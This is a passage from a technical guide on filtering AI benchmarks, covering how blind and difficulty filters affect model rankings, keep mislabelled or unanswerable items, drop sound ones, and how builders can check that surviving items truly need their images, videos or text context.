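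Leaving the filter models out of the ranking is simple and keeps the test set fixed when new models are released. But a good panel needs strong models, which are often the ones readers most want to compare. For a context filter, marking the filter models' scores is usually enough, because the effect on accuracy with the context is indirect and may be small. After a difficulty filter, it is better to leave the filter models out of the ranking, because their scores reflect the selection more than the models themselves.

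### When rankings hardly change

Some filters remove much of a benchmark with little effect on the ranking. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that shortens text benchmarks using seven open-weight models. It removes all but a random tenth of the items that all seven answer correctly with high confidence. It also removes items that all seven answer just as confidently from the options alone, and thins out near-duplicates.

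The method removed 68.9% of the questions in ARC, 43.0% in MMLU and 34.3% in CommonsenseQA. The researchers ranked 29 models, including the seven filter models, before and after filtering. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was between 0.95 and 0.98, so only about 4 to 10 of the 406 pairs swapped on each benchmark.

The voting rule explains much of this stability. An item that all seven models get right adds one point to each of their scores, so removing it cannot change their order. Phang and colleagues instead removed items that were easy for a single adversary. SMART filtering also left scores far enough apart that noise had less effect on the rankings, with the 11 models in the main comparison scoring between 38.9% and 74.3% on the filtered MMLU.

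The options-only test in SMART filtering removed less than 5% of any benchmark. SMART filtering aims to make evaluation more efficient and to separate models more clearly, so its developers count an unchanged ranking as a success. A context filter instead aims to remove points that models earn without the context. If some models depend on shortcuts more than others, a good context filter should change the ranking, and an unchanged ranking does not show that the filter worked.

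*MMGist*, a more recent example, reduced 23,250 image questions from 18 benchmarks to 7,262. It first removed 40.7% of them using a panel of five models that saw only the text, then removed questions that 12 models nearly always answered correctly with the image, and finally removed faulty questions. It ranked 27 models, including the five on the panel, before and after filtering. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean no change.

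Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the five filter models, fell from 18th to 22nd, the largest change for any model. The other four had no consistent disadvantage. GPT-5-Mini fell two places, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed where it was, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose one and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini rose two. The last three had started with the same rounded score, so their small changes mean little. The panel removed questions according to the five models' average accuracy, which probably limited each model's influence.

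Filtering can be unfair to a single model even when the rank correlation is high. If one of 27 models fell four places and the four below it each moved up one, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.994. The two rankings alone don't show whether Haiku fell because it had relied more on shortcuts or because the filter kept questions that it happened to guess wrong.

### What to report

A builder who publishes a filtered benchmark with a ranking should include:

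1. The exact version of every filter model, the voting rule, and whether the models answered with or without the context.
2. Any overlap between the filter models and the evaluated ones, distinguishing identical models, models with the same base or family, and other models from the same developer. How often each evaluated model makes the same mistakes as the panel is also useful, because developers' names can be a poor guide.
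3. Every evaluated model's score and rank on the full pool and on the surviving items, with 95% intervals. The average change in rank for filter models, their relatives and unrelated models should appear separately.
4. The ranking after removing the same number of items at random, repeated many times. This shows how much the order changes just because the benchmark is smaller.
5. For each filter model in the ranking, its rank on a version filtered without its vote. The builder can work this out from the saved answers if every model tried the full pool with the context. If Haiku returned to 18th place when the other four models did the filtering, its own vote would be the likely cause of its fall.

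## Sound items removed and faulty items kept

A filter can remove good items and keep bad ones even with a strong panel and a sensible voting rule. A model can sometimes answer without seeing the question by using the knowledge the question tests, which can lead the filter to remove a sound item. If the answer key is wrong, a right answer is scored as a failure, and the filter can keep the faulty item. The calculations so far left out both cases by assuming that a right blind answer comes from luck or a shortcut and that every answer key is correct.

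### Right answers that are no sign of a fault

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from 1,000 items each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models also saw the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right from the options alone. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer barely improved its score.

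The researchers then read 180 of three models' reasoning traces on ARC and found five strategies. In some traces, the model recalled a fact that made one option stand out as true. In others, it ruled out options that were false in themselves ("Spiders eat insects, not grass"), noted what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. The fifth strategy was to follow a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

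Of these strategies, only using a superficial cue clearly bypasses what the item tests, and it didn't work very well. On ARC, traces that did this had about half the odds of being right, with the other strategies held constant. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success. Guessing the question worked when the guess was good. Among the ARC traces that tried it, the guess matched the real question in 83% of the successes and 9% of the failures.

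One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the right answer, because the other three options are kitchen items. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the glass bottle. The question was sound and needed only better options, so deleting it would have been a waste.

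If a model answers an item by inferring the missing part, the item may still be sound, depending on what the benchmark is for. A model that infers an ARC question from its options and answers it has used knowledge of science, which is what ARC measures. But inferring what a missing X-ray probably shows is not reading an X-ray, so builders of image, video and reading benchmarks should still treat such an answer as evidence that the item is faulty.

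### What stated reasoning can establish

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. The models mostly kept the same answer when asked to reason first. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify which option a model had picked from its reasoning. The researchers also altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing it with a false statement, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

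These checks would catch traces unrelated to the answers, but a model that picked an option without reasoning and then wrote a plausible justification could pass the first two. The third check covers only obvious cues. The models may also have memorized some items, since ARC and MMLU have been public for years. A model trained on an item might easily "infer" its question. None of the inferred questions matched the original word for word, which makes simple recitation less likely. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right.

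*BenchMarker* applies this idea automatically. Three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. GPT-5 then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. The toolkit flags an item as having a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question does not match. On TruthfulQA, the models got 83% of the sampled items right from the options, but the toolkit flagged only 6%.

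GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Always answering "no shortcut" would have given 64% agreement. Two people who labelled the same 50 items agreed on 84%, so GPT-5 agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. But the people, like GPT-5, compared only the two questions. Their agreement shows that GPT-5 can recognise a matching question, but not that the answering model used the question to choose its answer.

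One TruthfulQA item has options that say what happens to swallowed watermelon seeds, so anyone can reconstruct the question. A model could do so and still choose an answer because the answer contains "no" or "nothing", a cue that Namjoo and colleagues found throughout the benchmark. The toolkit would judge that item sound, so 6% is probably too low for TruthfulQA, while 83% is too high. A reconstructed question that matches the original is a good reason to have a person check the item before deleting it, but not to keep it automatically.

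### Why wrong labels survive

The opposite mistake is to keep a faulty item because the models "fail" it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this for difficulty filters on images. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images. Guo ran many filters on these images, using 103 classifiers in all, and used the new labels to count how many of the images kept by the filters were originally mislabelled.

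By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the largest group got wrong. By the other relabelling, the figures were 15.7% and 69%. The two relabellings differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of images, but in both, labels were wrong much more often among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

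A difficulty filter can keep mislabelled images because a classifier that recognises the wolf in a photograph labelled "husky" gets no credit. For 71% of the images kept, at least one of the 66 classifiers had named something that the relabellers also found in the image. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what a difficulty filter is supposed to find.

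Guo expresses the effect as

θ = π × *c* / *f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, *c* is the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive, *f* is the share of all images that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. When all 66 classifiers had to fail, about 20.7% of the wrongly labelled images survived, but only 3.75% of all images did (leaving out those the relabellers were unsure about). This gives θ = 11.1% × 20.7% / 3.75% = 61%.

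The filter raised the share of wrong labels even though it removed almost four fifths of them, because it removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images. Stricter filters generally raised the share further. When the filter kept only images that a single ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, failed on, 28% of the remaining images had wrong labels. Each halving of the number of remaining images raised that share by a factor of about 1.4.

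Two benchmarks did not follow this pattern. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers got wrong. One person who relabelled 200 of them could not decide on 60 and found wrong labels on 10% of the rest, no more than in ImageNet itself. The classifiers used to build ImageNet-A had only 200 classes to choose from. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet, 24.1% of the remaining images had wrong labels, while a curve fitted to the other filters predicted 60.4%. Restricting the classes had removed many more images without making the filter any more biased towards mislabelled ones. People had also picked out clear images for the released version of ImageNet-A, which probably helped.

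The other exception is AdVQA, a set of image questions that people wrote to fool a model. Guo counted an answer as disputed if fewer than half of ten annotators had given it. Disputed answers made up 10.5% of AdVQA, compared with 19.2% of the ordinary dataset VQA v2. Guo attributes the difference to AdVQA's validation step, in which other people checked whether each question could be answered from its image and those that failed were dropped. Guo offered this explanation only after seeing the result, and the two datasets differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that human checking can outweigh the filter's effect.

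### From difficulty filters to blind filters

Guo's classifiers saw every image, so the 61% is not direct evidence about a blind filter. The same mechanism should operate there, but more weakly. When an item has no shortcut, a blind model guesses, and its guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. A wrong key therefore matters only when the model has a shortcut to the true answer. The filter then counts that answer as a failure and keeps the item, even though it can be answered without the context.

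This example uses the earlier imaginary pool of 700 sound and 300 leaking items, filtered with the same two-of-three rule, and assumes that 5% of the answer keys in each group are wrong.

| Items | In the pool | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right key | 665 | 561 |
| Sound, wrong key | 35 | 30 |
| Leaking, right key | 285 | 30 |
| Leaking, wrong key | 15 | 15 |

Wrong keys rise from 5% of the pool to 7% of the surviving items. If 700 items leaked instead of 300, the share would rise to 13%. A difficulty filter, which shows the models the context, would raise it much further. If each of the three models had a 90% chance of finding the true answer to any item, the same voting rule would leave a benchmark with 65% of its keys wrong.

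This is inferred from arithmetic, and the closest thing to a direct measurement is Guo's analysis of VQA-CE, a subset of VQA v2 in which simple shortcut rules give the wrong answer. Disputed answers made up 40.2% of the subset, about twice their share of VQA v2. Some of the rules use objects in the image, so the filter isn't blind, and a disputed answer isn't always wrong. But even in the most disputed of VQA v2's three answer types, only 34% of answers are disputed, so the subset's mix of types doesn't fully explain the 40.2%.

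An item that nobody can answer is a more serious problem for a blind filter than a wrong key. If a question refers to a table that is missing from the benchmark, models will fail it blind, and the filter will keep it as a question that needs the context. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), which uses questions from professional finance exams, all 17 models failed the same 188 items, and 141 of these had incomplete context. A benchmark builder can catch most such items by also running strong models with the context and reviewing the items they all get wrong.

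### Apparent failures in physics

Faulty items matter more as models improve, because models make fewer real errors while the faults remain. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine six physics benchmarks and decide, for each apparent error, whether the question or its reference answer was faulty, the grader had rejected a right answer, or the model was wrong.

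| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

The first four rows cover 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected answers from GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading OpenAI model. Only 12 of those rejections were due to the model's errors. For the last two benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions whether or not a model had failed them, so those rows count faulty questions more than failed answers.

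Some of the faults are obvious. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three times, but gives no distance, speed or other data. In a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18. If the grader in a blind filter for open-ended questions makes the same mistake and rejects a correct answer because of its form, the filter will keep an item it should have removed.

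HLE-Physics matches Guo's findings most closely because it is part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders kept questions that the leading models of the time had failed. At least 86 (43%) of its 202 text-only questions were faulty. After the researchers excluded these, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The physicists looked for faults only in questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise its score, and any faulty questions that it had "passed" are still there. CMT-Benchmark gives a fairer comparison, because experts checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The verdicts are also less certain than they appear in the table. On the first four benchmarks, two reviewers disagreed about 56 of the 196 questions that both had examined, and a third person settled them. Reviewers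 also saw a preliminary review written by AI, which may have influenced them. Even so, a very large number of verdicts would have to be wrong for the model to be responsible for most of the 250 failures.

Defective questions account for a much smaller share of wrong answers on other benchmarks. *KLEAR* (2026) classified 5,808 wrong answers on three benchmarks used to build a Korean test and attributed only 342 (6%) to defective questions. The physics figures come from questions that a very strong model had failed, in some cases five times in a row, so they should not be applied to wrong answers in general. They are a better guide to the share of defective questions among those that remain after a strict difficulty filter.

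### Losing whole kinds of question

A filter can damage a benchmark even if every remaining item is sound and has the correct answer. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that adversarial filtering can eliminate coverage of skills that a task requires but the filter model already has. The benchmark then no longer covers the task it is meant to test.

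A blind filter mostly removes questions on subjects where general knowledge helps a lot. Suppose a medical benchmark has 500 questions about common conditions and 500 about rare ones, and the filter removes 300 of the common and 125 of the rare. Common conditions fall from half of the benchmark to 35%. Both before and after filtering, model A gets 80% of the common questions and 50% of the rare ones right, while model B gets 60% and 65%. A leads by 65% to 62.5% before filtering, but B leads by 63.3% to 60.4% afterwards, even though neither model has changed and both may have used the image for every answer.

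The filter can also remove questions because their answers are typical. If 80 of 100 photographs show yellow bananas and the blind models always answer "yellow", the filter will remove all 80 and leave only green and brown ones. The removed items were fair tests of seeing, since any of those bananas might have been green. The remaining items reward a model for avoiding the obvious answer, and they can't be used to check whether it calls ripe bananas green. The medical equivalent would be a test with hardly any normal scans, which could not measure false alarms. The pruned version of VSI-Bench, described earlier, lost most of one kind of direction question and almost none of another.

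### Checking keys, removals and topics

The order of the checks matters, because an error that is rare in the pool can be common among the survivors.

Answer keys should be checked before filtering, because a wrong key corrupts both the filter's decision and the final score. For KMMMU, Lee and colleagues had annotators compare the extracted text and images with the original exam pages before any model filtered the questions.

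**Answer keys should be checked again after filtering.** KMMMU's difficulty filter kept only about 5% of the pool. If just 0.5% of the original keys had been wrong, and nearly all of those items had survived, they would make up almost 10% of the benchmark. The second check takes much less work than the first because so few items are left. Reviewers should start with items where several strong models, given the context, agree on an option other than the key. In *FinExam-10K*, all 17 models chose the same wrong option on 41 items. Such agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since accurate models often share mistakes. A second check is also essential if the builder has added options. *BenchMarker* estimates that questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, a harder version with distractors written by a language model. In one case, the key was "zero"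 and a new distractor read "does not change".

Models can help check labels but should not do it alone. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the labels of images that remained after difficulty filtering. When both called a label wrong, they were right 86% of the time, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, however, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a person had identified.

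A benchmark can stay hard after careful checking. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Classifiers not used in the filtering averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the confirmed ones, still far below their 79% on all of ImageNet.

**Reviewers should audit a random sample of the removed items.** They should first try to answer each one without the context, then read the context and decide whether the item needs it. They will always find some sound items. In the imaginary pool, the two-of-three rule removes 378 items, of which 109, or 29%, are sound. With a sample of 200, the 95% interval for such a figure is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. If the audit finds that 60% are sound, the rule is too strict for the pool. Reviewers can also note which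 items only need better options, like the one about the car engine.

The builder should count items by topic, question type, difficulty and correct answer, both before and after filtering. Drawing a fixed number of surviving items from each subject, as MMMU-Pro did, preserves the balance between subjects but not within them. If a topic has nearly disappeared, the builder can write new questions for it or filter it more leniently. If items with typical answers have disappeared, it is better to restore some of them and add matching items with unusual answers, so that neither kind of answer is a safe guess. Publishing scores by topic lets readers see whether a model's overall score fell because it did worse or because the questions it was good at were removed.

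## Checking that the surviving items need the whole context

A blind test shows at most that something in the context matters, not how much of it a model needs or how the model uses it. In the item about Mina's sister, a model given the passage could find the answer just by searching for the word "sister".

### Shortcuts that only the full input reveals

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated the problem with artificial versions of SNLI, the inference dataset described earlier. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), they added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. Together, the two words give away the label:

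| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

In the extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine pairs. Each word appears once with every label, so a model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't beat chance, which is 33%. A model trained on both can memorize the nine pairs and score 100% without understanding anything.

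Real data can have a similar fault. Feng and colleagues trained BERT-based classifiers on SNLI. A classifier given the premise and the hypothesis got 88.3% of items right, and one given the hypothesis alone got 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the classifier correctly chose contradiction. Children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

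Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to people, which is debatable here because a person might also expect a boy in front of a camera to smile. But the classifier got the item right without seeing the part of the premise that says he is smiling, and a hypothesis-only test would have classed the item as needing its premise.

An image benchmark could have the same weakness. Suppose most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs come from one hospital, whose scanner prints a mark in the corner. A blind model can't see the mark, so the items pass the filter, but a model trained on similar images can answer from the mark instead of the lungs. The builder could detect this by showing a trained model only the corners, but would first have to suspect that the corners matter. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every such shortcut in advance.

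### Whether models use the shortcuts

A shortcut in the data also doesn't prove that models use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote its premise so that the right answer changed. In one item, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

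A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items right, and about the same share of 300 from a related task. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it scored only 42% on items that changed from neutral to entailment. They conclude that a high score without the context is a warning that models might be ignoring it, but not proof that they are.

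Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, gave each hypothesis a random premise from another item. The label for the new pair should be neutral because the two sentences are unrelated. For items where a model had originally predicted a different label, they measured how often the new premise changed its answer.

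When the premise was removed, models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time, but models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. MNLI has strong shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis scored up to 61.7% on it, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most frequent label. But strong shortcuts don't always lead models to keep their answers. On three reading datasets, models given only part of the input beat the same kind of baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

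A model's accuracy can stay the same while its sensitivity to the premise changes. T5-large, a language model trained on MNLI, scored 89.3% and changed its answer for 71.5% of the mismatched premises. After Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to its training data, it still scored 89.3% but changed its answer 99.7% of the time.

The swap has its own weaknesses. A model will do well if it only checks whether the two sentences share words, because random pairs rarely share many. Random pairs are also sometimes related. SNLI's premises are photo captions, many of them about a man or a woman, and only 70% of the 50 mismatched pairs the researchers inspected were actually neutral, so they left SNLI out.

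A smaller change gives a more specific result. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models used to locate errors in the record of an AI agent's work. The researchers move one cue in the record and leave the error where it was, so any change in the model's verdict must come from moving the cue.

For Mina's item, a builder could change the passage to say "her sister Sue" and check that the model then answers Sue. That would show that the model uses that sentence, but not that it uses the rest of the passage.

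### Showing one image at a time

Some items come with several images and are meant to test whether a model can combine them. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 such items from 19 benchmarks. A single image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. A filter that withheld every image would have missed most of the items answerable with one image or none. The counts exclude items where the task is to find the right image or page, since one image is supposed to be enough for those.

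Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made most of these judgements, and a person settled their disagreements. When two people reviewed a sample of 1,000 items, they agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3%. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one item.

To measure how far one image gets a model, Cho and colleagues turned the other images grey and calculated a *recovery ratio*:

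ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none).

The accuracy with one image is an average over the choice of visible image. Suppose a model scores 30% with no images, 54% with one and 60% with all of them. Then ρ = (54 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.8, so one image provides four fifths of the accuracy gain from all the images.

Across 23 open models, the median ratio was 0.78 on items that the audit had removed because one image or the question alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on items that the benchmark kept. The two auditing models are proprietary, so little of this contrast comes from selecting items that the tested models got wrong. The contrast was similar when images from other items replaced the grey ones (0.65 and 0.14).

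A low ratio doesn't prove that an item needs several images. If an item has four images and only one contains the answer, a randomly chosen image will be the right one a quarter of the time, so the ratio will be about 0.25 even though one image is enough. To catch such items, the builder has to check whether the model succeeds with any one of the four images. That gives a guessing model four chances, and with four answer options and independent guesses it will be right at least once 68% of the time. Repeating the test with the options in different orders removes most of these lucky successes.

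Models also tend to answer from one image when an item needs more. On items the audit kept, 84.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers matched an answer it had given when it saw only one of the images. A randomly chosen wrong option would have matched 46.2% of the time. Two other models showed the same tendency. An item that needs all its images can therefore be sound even if a model uses only one, and marking the model's answer wrong is then fair.

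Cho and colleagues rewrote some items instead of deleting them. Each new option combines evidence from different images, so recognising one image isn't enough to answer the question. People judged that 98% of the rewritten items needed more than one image. The final benchmark includes 1,406 of them.

### Removing the evidence in steps

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests whether an assistant can use what a person said in earlier conversations, for example to write a summary or a plan. Each question should depend on several conversations. To check this, Qing, Shi and Vosoughi started with all the evidence and took it away.

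The filter removes a random set of conversations, then a second set, leaving about half. If there are eight, it might remove two and then another two. A model answers the question with all eight, with six and with four. Two other models compare the answers, and the question stays only if both judge that the answer got worse at each step.

If the judges are right, at least one conversation in each removed pair affects the answer. The four conversations that are never removed might not matter at all. A worse answer may still be good, because a plan can lose a detail and remain useful. Some questions will also pass by luck. If the removed conversations made no difference and every verdict were a coin toss, one question in 16 would pass, or one in four if the two judges always agreed.

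Qing and colleagues claim only that the questions are sensitive to the removals they sampled, which is fair. Removing each conversation separately would test all eight. But if two conversations contain the same fact, removing either one will change nothing, even though the model needs one of them.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Questions that can't be answered even with the context also pass a blind test, so a benchmark needs to check that the context is sufficient as well as necessary. *DR Pixel*, which ties each question about research papers to one page, tested both. First, a model had to answer correctly when shown the evidence from that page. This step removed 11% of the questions that reached it. A later step removed questions about figures and tables that a model could answer by searching only the text.

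In between, they removed questions that a model could answer from memory, then questions that could be answered with rules of thumb, such as assuming that a paper's own method beats its rivals. The second step removed 78% of the questions left after the first, so the memory test had evidently missed most of the questions a well-informed reader could guess.

People then rejected 536 of the 1,036 questions they reviewed, although all had passed the automatic checks. Common reasons were that the answer key contradicted the paper or that no single page was enough to answer the question. If a model matches the answer key when given the supplied evidence, that is therefore only weak proof that the evidence is sufficient, especially when the model and the key make the same mistake.

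The test of necessity shows that text alone was not enough to answer a question, but not that the question needs the particular page. GPT-5.4 retrieved the right page for 45.7% of the questions and answered 71.2% of those correctly, which accounts for 32.5 percentage points of its 51.9% score. The other 19 points or so came from questions for which it never retrieved the right page. The same result may appear elsewhere in the paper or in another paper, or the model may have guessed.

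### What the video adds

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, compared blind answers with answers based on video in four benchmarks about traffic accidents. They use two measures:

Blind Gap = blind accuracy − chance level

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − blind accuracy

The table gives averages for four models that can watch video.

| Benchmark | Blind accuracy | Accuracy with video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
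|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.25% | 48.64% | 33.25 | −4.62 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.91% | 62.61% | 21.91 | 15.70 |
| TrafficQA | 30.89% | 42.71% | 5.89 | 11.83 |
| AccidentBench | 29.97% | 33.05% | 4.73 | 3.09 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

VRU-Accident shows why a builder needs both measures. Its videos help more than those of any other benchmark here, but the models can also answer many of its questions without them. On MM-AU, the models did better without the videos. All its questions ask for the cause of an accident, and one answer is correct 234 times, so the text has a strong pattern. A small Visual Gain can also result from showing the models too few frames. AccidentBench includes videos of up to 16 minutes, and the models saw only 16 frames from each, which may not have been enough to answer.

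Both measures are averages over a whole benchmark. To select individual questions, Korkut and colleagues calculate a Shortcut Score, S = T − V. The first part, T, measures how confidently text-only models get the question right:

T = average of *right* × (1 − *H*),

where *right* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *H* is the model's uncertainty, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when it finds all the options equally likely. The second part, V, measures how much the video raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer:

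V = average of (*p* with video − *p* without) / (1 − 1/*K*),

where *K* is the number of options. They keep questions that score 0.1 or less.

Suppose two of three text-only models get a four-option question right, with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4. Then T = (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.47. If the video raises the probability of the right answer by 0.3 for each of two video models, V = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.40. The score is T − V = 0.07, so the question stays, although most of the text-only models can answer it. A question can also stay if every model gets it wrong and the video doesn't help, because T and V are then both close to 0. The score measures whether the video helps the chosen models, which is not quite the same as whether the question needs the video.

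Korkut and colleagues tested the filter on LLaVA-OneVision-8B, a model they had not used for scoring. They also tried B-Clean, which here removed every question that either of two video models answered correctly without the video.

| Questions | Number left | LLaVA's Blind Gap | LLaVA's Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU, unfiltered | 2,453 | 25.70 | −0.24 |
| MM-AU, Shortcut Score | 836 | 10.38 | 7.42 |
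| MM-AU, B-Clean | 701 | −5.02 | 8.56 (corrected) |
| VRU-Accident, unfiltered | 6,000 | 25.10 | 12.93 |
| VRU-Accident, Shortcut Score | 4,088 | 18.76 | 25.49 |
| VRU-Accident, B-Clean | 2,709 | −3.22 | 30.60 (corrected) |

The published table gives B-Clean Visual Gains of −19.91 and −10.65, which contradict the paper's definitions. On MM-AU, where chance is 20%, a Blind Gap of −5.02 means a blind accuracy of 14.98%. LLaVA scored 23.54% with video, so the gain should be +8.56. On VRU-Accident, it scored 52.38% with video and 21.78% without, so the gain should be +30.60. The published −10.65 equals the difference between LLaVA's accuracy with video on the filtered questions and on the original set, so the researchers may have subtracted the wrong number.

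With the correction, B-Clean did better than the Shortcut Score on both measures but kept fewer questions. B-Clean's results are probably inflated, because LLaVA's blind accuracy fell below chance on questions it had not helped to select, which suggests that it shares guesses with the two filter models. The Shortcut Score more clearly fell short, since LLaVA could still answer 43.76% of the VRU-Accident questions without the video after that filter, where chance is 25%.

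### Shortcuts that come back after training

Korkut and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models used to compute the Shortcut Score, on other traffic data. The model's Blind Gap on the filtered VRU-Accident questions rose from 12.2 to 20.3 points.

*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* describes a larger effect. The researchers applied the three-try blind filter described earlier to both the training and test questions, then trained the model with the videos. The training questions came from Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, and had answer options such as moving something left or right. The researchers filtered Perception Test, a different video benchmark, in the same way but did not use it for training.

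| Test questions | With video, before training | With video, after | Text only, before | Text only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 49.1% | 89.6% | 19.3% | 49.8% |
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 21.3% | 38.3% |

After training on questions that it had mostly been unable to answer from the text alone, the model could answer half of the test questions from the text alone. All seven models the researchers tried gained at least 20 points on this text-only test. A thousand training questions were enough for a large effect. Reshuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the models were probably learning from the wording of the options, not their position.

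This filter removed only about 10% of the training questions. Several strong models would have removed more, but finding patterns across many questions would still require a trained probe.

A higher text-only score doesn't mean that the model stopped using the video. On Something-Something v2, the advantage of having the video grew from 29.8 points to 39.8. On Perception Test it shrank from 39.8 to 22.8, and the researchers conclude that the shortcut displaced much of what the model had drawn from the video. It may have, but the model could also have learned to guess some answers from the text while still using the video for them when it was available. Giving the model the wrong video and counting how often it kept its answer would help to settle this.

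The researchers also trained a version of the model with a method that blocks most changes to how it processes text alone. This version scored 89.2% with the videos but only about 25%, the level of guessing, from the text. A model that scores 89% on Something-Something v2 may therefore be able to answer half of the questions without the videos, or it may do no better than guessing without them.

### What each check allows a builder to claim

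A builder can work through these checks, starting with whether the items are answerable at all:

| Check | Claim if the items pass |
|---|---|
| 1. Give strong models the full context, and have people review the keys | "These items can be answered from their context." |
| 2. Withhold the context from held-out models | "The models we tested do no better than chance without the context." |
| 3. Give back one part at a time, and look for any part that is enough | "No single part that we tried was enough for these models." |
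| 4. Put everything back, then remove each part in turn | "Removing any one part makes these models less accurate." |
| 5. Edit the context so that the right answer changes | "This model changes its answer when the relevant evidence changes." |
| 6. Train a model on similar items with their context, then repeat check 2 | "This training did not teach this model to answer without the context." |

Check 4 comes closest to showing that an item needs its whole context, but it tests only whole parts, as the builder divided them. If the parts are paragraphs, an item can pass even when one sentence from each paragraph is enough to answer it. When the task is to find the right page or image in a large collection, the builder should leave out check 3 and apply check 4 only to the page or image that holds the answer.

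Checks 3 and 4 each need one run per part, so an item with ten images takes 20 runs for every model. A builder who can't do that many runs for the whole benchmark can test a random sample. If 360 of 400 sampled items pass, the builder can report that about 90% of the benchmark would pass, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 93%, but won't know which of the untested items would fail.
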